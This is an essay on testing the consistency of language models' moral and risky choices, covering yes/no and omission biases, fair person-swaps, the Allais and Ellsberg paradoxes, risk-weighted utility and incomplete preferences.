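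The critics seem right about the final decision. Agamemnon either kills his daughter or doesn't, and if he does, both descriptions are true. But Bermúdez is right that a single description can hide something important. A model could learn to give the same answer to "Should he obey the goddess?" and "Should he murder his daughter?" by ignoring either the fleet or the child. Including both descriptions in every question avoids this, and the answer should then be the same whichever comes first.

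### Yes and no

Models are also sensitive to changes in wording that add no information and don't draw attention to a value. *SaGE* (Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues, 2024) put paraphrases of 10,000 moral questions to 11 models and checked whether each model's answers followed the same rules. GPT-4 was less consistent than GPT-3.5 Turbo.

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with people. When questions were reworded so that "yes" and "no" swapped meanings, most of the models leaned towards "no" either way, and so reversed their advice. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that, on everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, people's answers differed by an average of 4.6 percentage points between the two wordings,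 while the models' differed by 9.8 to 33.7 points. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) also found a lean towards "no", whether it expressed agreement or disagreement.

Answering "no" to both forms isn't always a contradiction. According to 404 Media, the Reddit questions ask whether the writer would be in the wrong for doing something, and whether they would be in the wrong for not doing it. If both choices are acceptable, the right answer is "no" each time. Similarly, someone who is undecided about a policy neither approves of nor opposes it. But people showed a much smaller gap on the same questions, so such cases probably don't explain most of the models' bias.

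Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, investigated the cause with 1.35 million trials on ten recent models. A model's "yes" can reflect its verdict, a tendency to choose that word, or the order in which the options are printed. Huang asked both whether the model approved of an act and whether it opposed the act, printing "yes" first in half the questions and "no" first in the rest. The bias is the probability that the model endorses the act when "yes" means endorsement, minus that probability when "no" does. It ranges from −1 to 1, with zero meaning no bias.

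For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, the bias was −0.91 when "yes" came first, so it answered "no" to almost everything. Huang attributes −0.70 of this to a preference for the word "no" and −0.21 to a preference for the last option. When "no" comes first, the two effects partly cancel, leaving a bias of −0.49.

GPT-5.6-Luna showed almost no bias on the yes-or-no questions. When it answered with neutral letters, it tended to affirm whatever the question proposed, whether approval or opposition, with a bias of 0.42. A developer whose only test was to swap "approve" for "oppose" would have missed this bias. More reasoning reduced it to 0.22 and also reduced Sonnet 4.5's bias, but some other biases persisted or changed form.

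The biases were largest on dilemmas where a model was nearly undecided, so a test of easy questions can make a biased model look sound. Letting models answer in their own words may work better. They committed to a course of action in 97.5 per cent of such answers, and two other models that classified the answers agreed 99.3 per cent of the time. The classifications also matched the tested models' ratings of the same acts fairly closely.

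### Doing and allowing

Cheung and colleagues also found that models favoured inaction more strongly than people did, a tendency known as omission bias. 404 Media reports that, in questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time whether or not it required them to act. The models chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25 per cent of the time when it meant carrying on as before.

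Chatbot training may cause both biases. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 showed them, while the pretrained version and one fine-tuned on psychology experiments did not. Human raters may have rewarded cautious answers one at a time without noticing that the answers conflicted with each other.

In a newer test, *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 218 pairs of questions. In one pair, a friend can put down a badly injured deer. In the first question, the friend waits for your instruction, and in the second, the friend will go ahead unless you stop them. A model that says "no" to giving the instruction and "no" to stopping the friend lets the deer suffer in the first case and die in the second. The table shows the results for five of the models, in per cent.

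| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Same outcome favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0 | 0.9 | 44.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8 | 4.6 | 65.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0 | 2.3 | 52.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0 | 4.6 | 84.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3 | 22.7 | 71.0 |

In each model family tested at two sizes, the larger model did better. Gemini had the lowest omission bias but often made the opposite error, so penalising a model for answering "no" to both versions of a question could simply teach it to intervene. The rates also depend on how Lee and colleagues chose the questions. They asked a model to answer as five kinds of moral philosopher and kept the questions on which the philosophers favoured opposite outcomes. Omission bias averaged 30 per cent on these questions and about 17 per cent on questions drawn at random from the full collection.

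This swap changes what the agent does, unlike the swap between "approve" and "oppose". Many people think that killing is worse than letting die, and that stopping someone else from acting needs its own justification. They could refuse to order the deer's death and also refuse to stop the friend, without confusion. Lee and colleagues assume that a philosopher who applies a view consistently will favour the same outcome in both cases. That holds for a utilitarian, but not for a Kantian who cares about what the agent does as well as what happens.

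Some cases are harder to defend. Lee and colleagues mention a model that would let a scheduled surgery proceed but would not schedule one for a patient with the same condition and risks. The booking might show that a surgeon thought the operation worthwhile. If the question rules that out, it is hard to see why the booking should decide whether to operate.

### Exchanging people

Swapping the two people in a judgment is a familiar test of fairness. If Ann may not read Ben's private letters, then Ben may not read Ann's, unless they differ in a relevant way. The human rights test that Alizadeh and colleagues used applies the same idea to groups.

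Suppose Maria sees two children drowning in a river and can save only one. Leo, on the left, is her son, and Tom, on the right, is the son of a stranger called Pavel. Most people think Maria may save Leo, and many think she should. If the boys trade places, she should swim to the right instead. A test that swapped the boys and required the same answer would count this change as an error.

Philosophers call Maria's reason agent-relative, because a full statement of it has to refer to her. Anyone has a reason to save a drowning child, but only Leo's parents have the further reason that he is their son. Promises and professional roles also create special obligations, which a person owes only to certain people.

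A better test exchanges everyone, along with their relationships. Write x for a case, J(x) for the judgment about it, and σ for an exchange of Maria with Pavel and of Leo with Tom. The crude test requires J(σ(x)) = J(x), so that the judgment never changes. The better one requires

J(σ(x)) = σ(J(x))

If Maria may save Leo, then Pavel, in her position, may save Tom. This allows parents to favour their own children but gives every parent the same permission.

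Some utilitarians accept parents' favouritism towards their own children only as far as it makes children in general better off. Derek Parfit raised a related objection to favouritism in 1984. Suppose that Maria and Pavel can each give their own child a benefit of 1 or the other's child a benefit of 2. If both favour their own child, each child gets 1, but if both help the other's child, each gets 2. So when both parents follow the rule "put your own child first", their children end up worse off. A defender can reply that the parents should agree to help each other's child, but that Maria still has a special reason to help her own child when no such agreement is possible.

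The two sides can still agree that Leo's survival is no better than Tom's from an outsider's point of view. The crude test is therefore reasonable for judgments about which outcome is better, if the boys' prospects and the effects on others are the same. It also suits some roles, such as that of a surgeon who allocates kidneys and should not put their own child first.

People's identities affect models' choices. Xu, Zhu and Yan gave nine models ethical dilemmas involving protected attributes (characteristics such as race that discrimination law covers). In 50,400 trials, every model showed significant biases, and their direction varied with the model and the dilemma. A rescuer choosing between two people who differ only in race should ignore race. Age is more controversial, as the dispute over the old woman and the athlete shows. A disability can affect what help someone needs.

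### Which swaps to enforce

Developers can safely penalize a model for changing its judgment when a program shuffles or relabels the options. They can do the same when a question asks about opposition instead of approval, if the model may also answer "neither". They can also do so when a case swaps people along with all their relationships, if the people differ only in name.

Changing a description is safe if every version includes the same relevant facts and the model has been told that the wording is not a hint. Swapping only some of the people, or turning an act into an omission, first requires a moral judgment. In the deer case, someone has to decide whether interfering with the friend needs its own justification. If it does, a model that answers "no" to both questions may be right.

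## Independence, risk and fairness

The judgments so far have mostly compared outcomes that are certain, but a doctor or a rescuer usually chooses between acts whose results depend partly on chance. For these choices, the axiom of independence requires that an agent's preference between two gambles stay the same when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third gamble. Thoughtful people break this axiom, or a closely related one, out of caution, out of fairness, or because they don't know the chances. A weaker axiom that permits choices made for one of these reasons may still forbid choices made for the others.

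### The Allais choices

The economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known case in 1953. Suppose someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets at random. You choose between A and B, and separately between C and D.

| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $1 million | $5 million | Nothing |
| C | Nothing | $1 million | $1 million |
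| D | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Most people prefer A to B and D to C, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022). A guarantees a fortune, so risking it on B seems foolish. C and D will both probably pay nothing, so one may as well try for D's larger prize.

No utility function produces this pattern. Set u(nothing) = 0 and u($1 million) = 1, and let v be the utility of $5 million. Preferring A to B requires

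1 > 0.89 + 0.10v, so v < 1.1

Preferring D to C requires

0.10v > 0.11, so v > 1.1

The choices seem wrong because they violate the statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle. If one of the first 89 tickets comes up, A and B pay the same, and so do C and D. Only the last 11 tickets can make a difference, and on those A is identical to C and B to D. Anyone who prefers A to B should therefore prefer C to D.

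*Risk and Rationality*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes three responses to the conflict between common choices and expected utility: calling the choices irrational, redescribing the outcomes until the conflict disappears, or giving up expected utility.

### Giving more weight to the worse outcomes

Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, gives up expected utility and replaces it with risk-weighted expected utility. The formula starts with the worst outcome, since the agent will get at least that much, and adds each possible improvement in turn. List the outcomes from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ, and let Pᵢ be the probability of getting xᵢ or something better. Then

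REU = u(x₁) + r(P₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(Pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

The function r sets how much an improvement with probability p counts. It never falls as p rises, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², an improvement with a 50 per cent chance counts for a quarter of its value, so the agent gives worse outcomes more weight than expected utility does.

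In Buchak's example, someone can keep a dull but stable job, with utility 4, or join a start-up. The start-up has a 20 per cent chance of yielding utility 1, a 50 per cent chance of 4, a 29 per cent chance of 6 and a 1 per cent chance of 7. Its expected utility is 4.01, slightly higher than the job's. With the risk function r(p) = p², its risk-weighted expected utility is only 3.10, and with r(p) = √p it is 4.88. Buchak thinks that people with any of these attitudes to risk can be rational.

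The same formula permits the Allais choices. Let r(p) = p², and let the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million be 0, 1 and 1.5.

- A scores 1.
- B scores 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 0.5, or about 0.985.
- C scores 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121.
- D scores 0.10² × 1.5 = 0.015.

With this r, any utility for $5 million between 1.21 and 2.99 gives the common pattern.

The theory also separates two reasons for avoiding risk. One person loves coffee but can't tolerate more than one cup. Another would enjoy a second cup as much as the first but wants to be sure of getting one. Both prefer one cup to a coin toss between none and two. Expected utility theory can explain this preference only by treating the second cup as worth less than the first, but the second person values both cups equally.

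That explanation implies implausible choices when the stakes grow. In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin proved that an expected-utility maximizer who, at any level of wealth, would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning a prize, no matter how large the prize. Someone who values every dollar equally but has r(p) = p² also refuses the small bet, because −100 + 0.25 × 210 = −47.5. However, this person accepts the larger bet if the possible gain exceeds $3,000.

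The philosopher James Joyce suggests that the Allais choices may instead come from irrational habits. People feel losses more strongly than gains, and being offered a sure million may make them feel the money is already theirs. Buchak (2017), in *Replies to Commentators*, grants that this is true of some people. In a 2003 experiment by Adam Oliver that used health outcomes instead of money, 14 of 38 participants showed the Allais pattern. Of the seven who explained both choices, two gave reasons like Buchak's, two gave reasons like Joyce's, and three mixed both kinds. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that the same choices can reflect either a considered attitude to risk or a mistake.

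Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg object that a million dollars is itself a gamble, since it may lead to a good life or a bad one. When they replaced each prize with a wide enough spread of possible utilities, risk-weighted utility no longer produced the Allais pattern in the examples they tried. Buchak answers that the pattern can return if money mainly makes the worst lives less likely, and that people in a thought experiment treat the prizes as final. The objection is more troubling for moral advice, where "the patient survives" also covers many possible lives. An adviser using expected utility can replace those lives with their average utility, but one using risk-weighted utility can't, and would have to describe each outcome much more fully.

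### Regret

A defender of independence can try redescribing the outcomes. Someone who gets nothing from B has passed up a sure million, and the regret makes this worse than getting nothing from D. If these are different outcomes, the two choices no longer violate independence.

The regret may have to be enormous, however. If $5 million has a utility of 1.5, an expected-utility maximizer prefers A to B only if getting nothing with regret has a utility below −4, which makes the regret more than four times as bad as a million dollars is good. If $5 million has a utility of 1.15, a utility below −0.5 is enough. Regret also can't explain the choices of someone who picks a gamble for a stranger who will never learn what the alternatives were. As with Maurice's holidays, someone also has to decide which differences between outcomes count.

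### A fair toss

Fairness is another reason to break independence. The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that when two people have equal claims to something they can't share, it can be better to give each a fair chance than to give it outright to either. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, describes a mother with one indivisible treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent between giving it to Abigail and giving it to Benjamin, but she would rather toss a coin than do either.

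Independence forbids this preference. If it is equally good for either child to get the treat, replacing Abigail with Benjamin on one side of the coin can't change the value of the toss. But Benjamin then gets the treat however the coin lands, so the original toss can be no better than simply giving it to him. If each outcome has a utility of 10, the toss has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10. Buchak's formula also gives 10, whatever r is, because neither outcome is better than the other. The mother prefers the toss because it gives the children equal chances, not because she is cautious. That equality is a property of the whole gamble, not of either outcome.

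Redescription is more convincing here than in the Allais case. If the mother picks Abigail without a toss, Benjamin has a complaint that he wouldn't have after losing a fair toss, whether or not he feels disappointed. If getting the treat fairly has a utility of 11 and getting it by favouritism has a utility of 10, her preference for the toss is consistent with expected utility.

But the axioms also require her to rank every gamble over the new outcomes. One such gamble gives Abigail a 100 per cent chance of "winning the treat in a fair toss", which is impossible, because a toss that Abigail is certain to win isn't fair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by Richard Bradley and Orri Stefánsson that lets the value of what happens depend on what might have happened instead. This proposal can permit both the mother's preference and the Allais choices.

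A developer could do harm by leaving fairness out of the outcome descriptions. Suppose two patients have equal claims to a kidney, and the test describes each outcome only by who receives it. Training for independence would then teach a model that a lottery is no better than letting the doctor pick a favourite.

The mother faces another difficulty after the coin toss. Suppose Abigail wins. Benjamin points out that his mother prefers a toss to giving Abigail the treat, and asks for another toss. If his mother always agreed, nobody would ever get the treat. Her natural answer is that he has had his chance.

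### Choosing over time

Critics argue that agents who violate independence choose badly over a series of decisions. Suppose an agent with the risk function and utilities from the Allais example chooses between A and B in two stages. An official announces whether the winning ticket is among the first 89. If it is, the agent gets $1 million. If it isn't, the agent can take $1 million or a 10/11 chance of $5 million. Planning to take the million amounts to choosing A, and planning to gamble amounts to choosing B.

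At the start, the agent prefers A. But if the ticket is not among the first 89, the gamble scores (10/11)² × 1.5, or about 1.24, against 1 for the million, so the agent will gamble and end up with B. An agent who foresees this would accept $999,000 at the start instead of playing, although a policy of always taking the million would have paid the full million. The agent would also pay not to hear the announcement until after choosing, even though the information is free.

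Machina's answer, like the mother's, is that at the second stage the agent should still take account of the 89 tickets that might have come up, and so keep to A. This makes sense for the mother, because Benjamin's lost chance makes the result fair to him. It is less clear why a risk that has already passed should make the remaining gamble less attractive.

Buchak responds to a related argument about bets. Jacob values every dollar equally and has r(p) = p². One bookmaker offers him, for 10 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if an event with a probability of 0.3 occurs. Another offers him 50 cents to agree to pay $1 if the same event occurs. Together, the two bets leave him 40 cents richer for certain. But taken separately, the ticket is worth only 9 cents to him (0.3² = 0.09), and he would want 51 cents to accept the other bet (1 − 0.7² = 0.51), so he seems bound to refuse both.

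Buchak replies that Jacob would do so only if he ignored what was coming next. If he knows about both offers, he will compare whole plans and accept both. If he doesn't know about the second offer, he misses a gain he couldn't have foreseen, which isn't irrational.

This works for Jacob because he still wants the second bet after taking the first. In the two-stage lottery, the agent no longer wants to follow the plan when the time comes, so planning ahead works only if the agent has the resolve to follow through. As with money pumps, such resolve may satisfy a developer who cares only about behaviour. But a language model is often given one stage of a decision without the earlier ones, and then it has no plan to follow.

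Comparing whole plans also limits how cautious a widely used model should be. Suppose one rescue is certain to save 100 people, while another has an 89 per cent chance of saving 100, a 10 per cent chance of saving 500 and a 1 per cent chance of saving nobody. Someone who faces this choice once might reasonably take the certain rescue. But a model that advises on 1,000 such choices, all independent, would save 100,000 people if it always recommended the certain rescue and about 139,000 if it always recommended the gamble. The chance that the gambles would save fewer than 100,000 in total is almost zero.

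### Unknown chances

The Allais choices involve known probabilities. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. The table shows what four bets pay when someone draws a ball.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 2 | Nothing | $100 | Nothing |
| 3 | $100 | Nothing | $100 |
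| 4 | Nothing | $100 | $100 |

Most people prefer bet 1 to bet 2 and bet 4 to bet 3. For an expected-utility maximizer, the first preference implies that red is more likely than black, and the second implies the reverse. No single assignment of probabilities fits both. The choices violate the sure-thing principle, because yellow pays the same in both bets of each pair and so shouldn't affect the decision.

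Economists call this kind of caution ambiguity aversion, and there is a serious case for it. Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin imagined someone who can bet on three tennis matches. In the first, she knows the players are evenly matched. In the second, she knows nothing about the players. In the third, she knows that one player is much better, but not which one. She has no more reason to back one player than the other in any match, yet it seems reasonable to bet only on the first. Similarly, a doctor may trust a 50 per cent success rate from a large trial more than a guess of 50 per cent about an untested drug.

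Worst-case expected utility turns this caution into a rule. The agent considers every set of probabilities that fits the evidence and values each option by its lowest expected utility. If $100 has a utility of 1, the four bets score 1/3, 0, 1/3 and 2/3, which matches the common pattern of choices. The rule can be too pessimistic, since it gives the black bet no value. A milder rule averages the lowest expected utility with the expected utility under the agent's best estimate. If the best estimate is 30 black balls and the two get equal weight, the scores are 1/3, 1/6, 1/2 and 2/3, and the pattern remains.

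The economist Howard Raiffa pointed out that ignorance of the mix matters less if you can pick the colour. If you toss a coin to choose between betting on black and yellow, you have exactly a one in three chance of winning, whatever the mix. This is a good reply to someone who refuses to bet on either colour, but it doesn't apply when only black is on offer.

Worst-case agents can also make inconsistent choices over time. Suppose such an agent plans to take bet 4, then learns that the ball isn't yellow and may choose again between red and black. The chance of red is at worst one in three, if all 60 unknown balls are black, but the chance of black could be zero. The agent therefore switches to red and ends up with bet 3.

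### How language models choose between gambles

Tak and colleagues tested each of the four axioms with its own kind of question, and allowed "Indifferent" as an answer:

- For completeness, a model compared two options in both orders and had to pick the same one each time. An answer that the options were incomparable counted as a violation.
- For transitivity, it compared all the pairs in a trio, such as telling a lie that saves a life, telling a truth that costs a life, and staying silent at the cost of a life.
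- For continuity, it chose between $20 for certain and a gamble between $30 and $10. The chance of $30 rose from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of five, and the model had to switch to the gamble only once.
- For independence, it compared two gambles before and after the researchers mixed both with a third.

Andrews describes the violations as widespread. According to Tak and colleagues, models that answer without reasoning first are too inconsistent to serve as economic agents. Making a model act afraid, angry, sad or joyful lowered compliance modestly, and stronger emotions lowered it more.

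These tests are poor evidence about the Allais pattern. The continuity and independence prompts included an instruction to maximize monetary gain, which leaves little room for caution. In the printed independence example, one option gives a 67 per cent chance of $30 and the other a 67 per cent chance of $20, and both otherwise pay $10, so choosing the better option only requires comparing $30 with $20.

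Other experiments did not specify a goal. With reasoning on, Qwen3 4B, a small open model, switched sharply from a sure amount to a gamble when the gamble's expected payoff exceeded the sure amount. It also showed little sign of weighing losses more heavily than gains.

The models behaved very differently when the chances were unknown. Tak and colleagues had them choose between a bet on an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls and the same bet on an urn with 50 balls in an unknown mix. Most models chose the known urn almost every time, far more often than people typically do. The chat version of OLMo 3 7B seemed neutral because its choices depended mostly on the order of the options.

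This preference may not violate any axiom. Red was always the winning colour, so a model might have assigned a lower probability to drawing red from the unknown urn. A better test would repeat the choice with black as the winning colour. Someone who strictly prefers the known urn in both cases can't be following any single set of probabilities.

### Weaker axioms

Ambiguity aversion may be desirable in a system that faces real uncertainty, and the weaker axioms that Andrews suggests would permit it. In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler found axioms that characterize worst-case expected utility. They require independence only when the third option in the mixture is a sure thing. Variational preferences are a broader class, in which the value of an option f is

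V(f) = minₚ [EUₚ(f) + c(p)]

Here p is a possible set of probabilities, and c(p) is larger the less plausible p is. A far-fetched disaster therefore counts for less than a likely one. Worst-case expected utility is the special case in which c is zero for every set of probabilities the agent takes seriously and infinite for the rest.

Economists have developed tests of whether a finite set of choices fits these theories, so a program could apply them to a model's answers. The theories permit different patterns of choice when outcomes keep their simple descriptions.

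| Theory | Allais choices | Mother's toss | Ellsberg choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | No | No | No |
| Risk-weighted expected utility | Yes | No | No |
| Worst-case or variational | No | No | Yes |

Worst-case and variational theories treat known chances just as expected utility does, so they don't allow the Allais choices. Risk-weighted utility assigns one probability to each event, so it can't explain the Ellsberg choices. A developer who adopts a weaker theory because it sounds more tolerant may therefore still penalize the judgments it was supposed to protect. Dillenberger (2015) discusses later examples by Machina that are also hard for several theories of ambiguity to explain.

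These theories still impose constraints. A model that follows Buchak's theory must use the same r throughout a batch, so it can't be cautious with one patient and reckless with another in the same situation. All the theories in the table also require dominance, which forbids choosing an option that turns out worse whatever happens. Qwen3 4B violated dominance when Tak and colleagues told it to act afraid and asked whether it was morally better to save one life for certain or to take a gamble that would save either three lives or five. It chose to save one, an answer that no reasonable attitude to risk supports.

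Even dominance needs an exception for fairness. If tossing the coin meant losing a crumb of the treat, either result would be slightly worse than giving one child the whole treat, judged only by who gets how much. The mother might still reasonably toss the coin. A developer can safely penalize violations of dominance when chances matter only as a means to good results, but not when people have a claim to a fair chance.

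## Completeness and values that resist ranking

Buchak's theory and worst-case expected utility relax independence, but both keep completeness, so they require every pair of options to be ranked. Someone choosing between two very different careers may have all the facts and still have no ranking. Their choice won't show this, because they have to pick something. Philosophers instead test for this by asking what happens when one option gets slightly better.

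### The small improvement argument

Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, compares a career as a corporate lawyer with one as a philosopher. Let L be the legal career, P the philosophical one, and L+ the same legal career with an extra $1,000 in pay. Many people would accept three judgments:

1. Neither L nor P is better than the other.
2. L+ is better than L.
3. L+ is not better than P.

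If L and P were equally good, anything better than L would also be better than P, so L+ would be better than P. Since it isn't, L and P are not equally good. Neither is better than the other, so completeness fails.

R. Duncan Luce published a version of this argument about preferences in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa. In 1986 the philosopher Joseph Raz applied it to values, using the example of a lawyer and a clarinettist.

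A small improvement can also show why someone has no preference between two options. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) describes two pots that each hold ten dollar bills. Adding a dollar to either pot makes the person prefer it, so they were indifferent between the two. But if the choice is between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, the person may still have no preference after a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap.

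Chang also gives a version of the argument that doesn't depend on judging one particular pair. In this version, a legal career starts out so badly paid that it is worse than P, and its salary rises a dollar at a time until it is better than P. If completeness holds, at most one salary makes the two careers equal, so a change of no more than two dollars takes the legal career from worse to better. Chang finds it implausible that so little money could do this. One of the main objections is based on the argument's resemblance to the paradox of the heap.

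### Incomparability, parity, vagueness or ignorance

Raz concludes that the two careers are incomparable, meaning that there is no truth about how they compare overall, though there are good reasons for choosing either. Raz also thinks that some relationships require people to refuse certain comparisons. Many people would be indignant if a stranger offered them a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. Raz's explanation is that being a companion partly consists in not treating companionship and money as comparable. Raz rejects the explanation that companionship is worth more than money, because it would imply that anyone who gave up companionship for money was acting against reason. Completeness would require a model to rank every sum as better than, worse than or exactly as good as the month with the spouse.

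Chang thinks that the careers can be compared, but that "better", "worse" and "equally good" are not the only possible results. Her argument uses Mozart and Michelangelo, neither of whom seems more creative than the other. She imagines a series of sculptors, starting with Michelangelo, each slightly worse than the one before in a single respect. The last, Talentlessi, is so bad that Mozart is clearly more creative. Chang holds that one small change in a single respect can't make two comparable artists incomparable. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, so he must be comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. If neither is more creative and they aren't equally creative, they must stand in a fourth relation, which Chang calls being "on a par". Critics reply that this is another heap argument, since it assumes that many small changes can't add up to a large one.

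Broome explains such cases by vagueness, much as Nebel explains the pain series. On his view, it may be neither true nor false that the philosophical career is better, whereas Raz and Chang would say it is false. Broome's main argument relies on the principle that if it is false that B is better than A, but not false that A is better than B, then A is better than B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* reports that other philosophers have found many counterexamples to this principle. A simpler argument is that we already know words like "better" can be vague, so we should try to explain hard cases by vagueness before adding a new relation.

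The remaining explanation is that one career is better or they are exactly equal, and we don't know which. Chang replies with a choice between coffee and tea. If you have tasted both and neither tastes better to you, it is hard to see what fact you are missing. The philosopher Jeff McMahan suggested that your memory of the coffee may have faded by the time you try the tea, so Chang offers the example of two dresses hanging side by side.

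These replies are convincing for tastes, but people don't have the same authority over moral questions. Chang's other example is a hiring committee that studies two candidates' work exhaustively and concludes that neither has shown more talent. She says the committee has evidence that neither is better, not just a lack of evidence. But the members could have studied all the work and still be unable to tell which candidate is better.

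Developers may not have to settle this dispute. On all four accounts, a person can reasonably decline to say which career is better, and a $1,000 raise need not change that. The accounts differ more about which career to choose. Someone who merely doesn't know which career is better could assign probabilities to the possible rankings and pick the career with the higher expected value, and $1,000 might then decide the choice. More investigation might also show which career is better, but not if the careers are incomparable or on a par.

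### Agreement among several utility functions

An agent without complete preferences can still satisfy strict mathematical conditions. Robert Aumann studied utility without completeness in 1962, and in 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved a representation theorem for such agents. It replaces the single utility function with a set U and requires them all to agree:

X ≽ Y if and only if EUᵤ(X) ≥ EUᵤ(Y) for every u in U

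The careers need only two functions, one that gives more weight to pay and one that gives more weight to freedom.

| | L | L+ | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay matters more | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Freedom matters more | 3 | 3.5 | 8 |

Both functions rank L+ above L, but the first ranks both legal careers above P and the second ranks them below it. The agent therefore prefers L+ to L but has no preference between P and either legal career, as in the small improvement argument. If a large enough raise took the legal career above 8 on the second function, both functions would rank it above P and the agent would prefer it.

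*Money-Pump Arguments* describes an example of Aumann's in which someone who likes tea best and coffee least compares a cup of cocoa with a lottery between the other two. Several utility functions represent this person's preferences. All of them assign 1 to tea and 0 to coffee, but their values for cocoa range from 0.4 to 0.6. The person prefers the lottery if the chance of tea is above 60 per cent and the cocoa if it is below 40 per cent. Between those figures they prefer neither, and no probability makes the lottery exactly as good as the cocoa. The continuity axiom in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem would require such a probability.

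### A bonus in a closed box

Gaps in preference cause a further problem when the agent doesn't know which prize it will get. Hare's *Take the sugar* (2010) describes people whose lack of preference survives "mild sweetening", a small improvement to either option. Doody's *Hard Choices Made Harder* presents Hare's puzzle with two holidays, skiing and the beach. You have no preference between them, and adding $20 to either wouldn't change that. Someone has tossed a fair coin to decide which of two closed boxes holds the ski voucher and which holds the beach voucher, then added $20 to one of the boxes.

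| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Box with the bonus | Skiing + $20 | Beach + $20 |
| Plain box | Beach | Skiing |

The argument for taking the bonus is that, before anyone adds the $20, both boxes offer the same prizes with the same chances, so you should be indifferent between them. The $20 makes one box better than it was, however the coin landed. Since you were indifferent before, you should now prefer that box.

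One can argue against this requirement by considering each result of the toss. If the coin landed heads, the choice is between skiing with $20 and the beach, and you don't prefer either. You also have no preference if it landed tails. So you know you would have no preference if you saw inside both boxes, and it seems odd that not looking should give you one. Miriam Schoenfield and others defend this side, while Hare and Wlodek Rabinowicz take the other. In *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening*, Bader (2017) also argues for comparing the overall chances of good outcomes, even when some outcomes can't be compared.

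Requiring all the utility functions to agree favours the box with the bonus. Suppose one function gives skiing 10 and the beach 4, another reverses those numbers, and $20 adds 0.1. Each function then gives the plain box an expected utility of 7 and the box with the bonus 7.1. Favouring the bonus seems especially reasonable for a model that advises many people. Whichever box it recommends, about half of them will go skiing and half to the beach, but recommending the bonus gives everyone another $20. The case is less clear for one person making one choice, but a penalty based on this rule would still train the model to favour the bonus.

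### Money pumps and memory

Preferential gaps may also allow a kind of money pump, which Chang described in 1997. If you have L+ and someone offers you P in exchange, you might accept, since you don't prefer L+ to P. If they then offer you L for P, you might accept that too, and you would have given up $1,000 in pay for nothing.

Your preferences don't force you to accept either trade, whereas the job candidate with cyclic preferences was under pressure to accept. Thornley therefore suggests never choosing an option worse than one you have already turned down. You turned down L+ when you took P, so you now refuse L. Thornley shows that this policy blocks every money pump of this kind. It also never requires you to act against a preference, as long as your strict preferences are transitive, you know all the offers in advance and you can predict your own later choices.

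Gustafsson's objection concerns the second offer. You have no preference between P and L, so choosing L doesn't seem irrational by itself. He argues that a rule against the whole sequence can't help unless it makes one of the choices in it irrational, because you can only make one choice at a time. If neither choice is irrational, the fault must lie in the preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) takes Thornley's policy as a reason to doubt Gustafsson's assumption that a choice should depend only on what can still happen.

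Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have the better argument here. To stick to a plan, someone with cyclic preferences may have to act against one of them, but someone with a gap between P and L does not. Having given up a better version of L seems a good reason to refuse L. In *Pick the sugar*, Seamus Bradley likewise concludes that an agent can have incomplete preferences and still choose rationally over time.

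The policy can be too strict when people change their minds. Someone might leave law for philosophy, regret it, and accept a slightly worse legal job than the one they left. Broome thinks this is not irrational if they disown the decision to leave. He sees a problem only if they endorse both decisions at the same time.

As in the two-stage lottery, following the policy also requires memory, so a model given only the second offer can't do it. A fair test would include what the person has already turned down.

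### How a forced choice creates a ranking

Suppose a tester makes a model with the preferences described above choose from every pair. The model always picks L+ over L and chooses at random in each of the other two pairs, so four results are equally likely.

| L or P? | L+ or P? | What the tester sees |
|---|---|---|
| L | L+ | The ranking L+, L, P |
| P | L+ | The ranking L+, P, L |
| P | P | The ranking P, L+, L |
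| L | P | A cycle: L+ over L, L over P, P over L+ |

In three out of four cases, the tester infers a consistent ranking that the model doesn't have. In the rest, the tester finds a cycle and penalizes the model for it.

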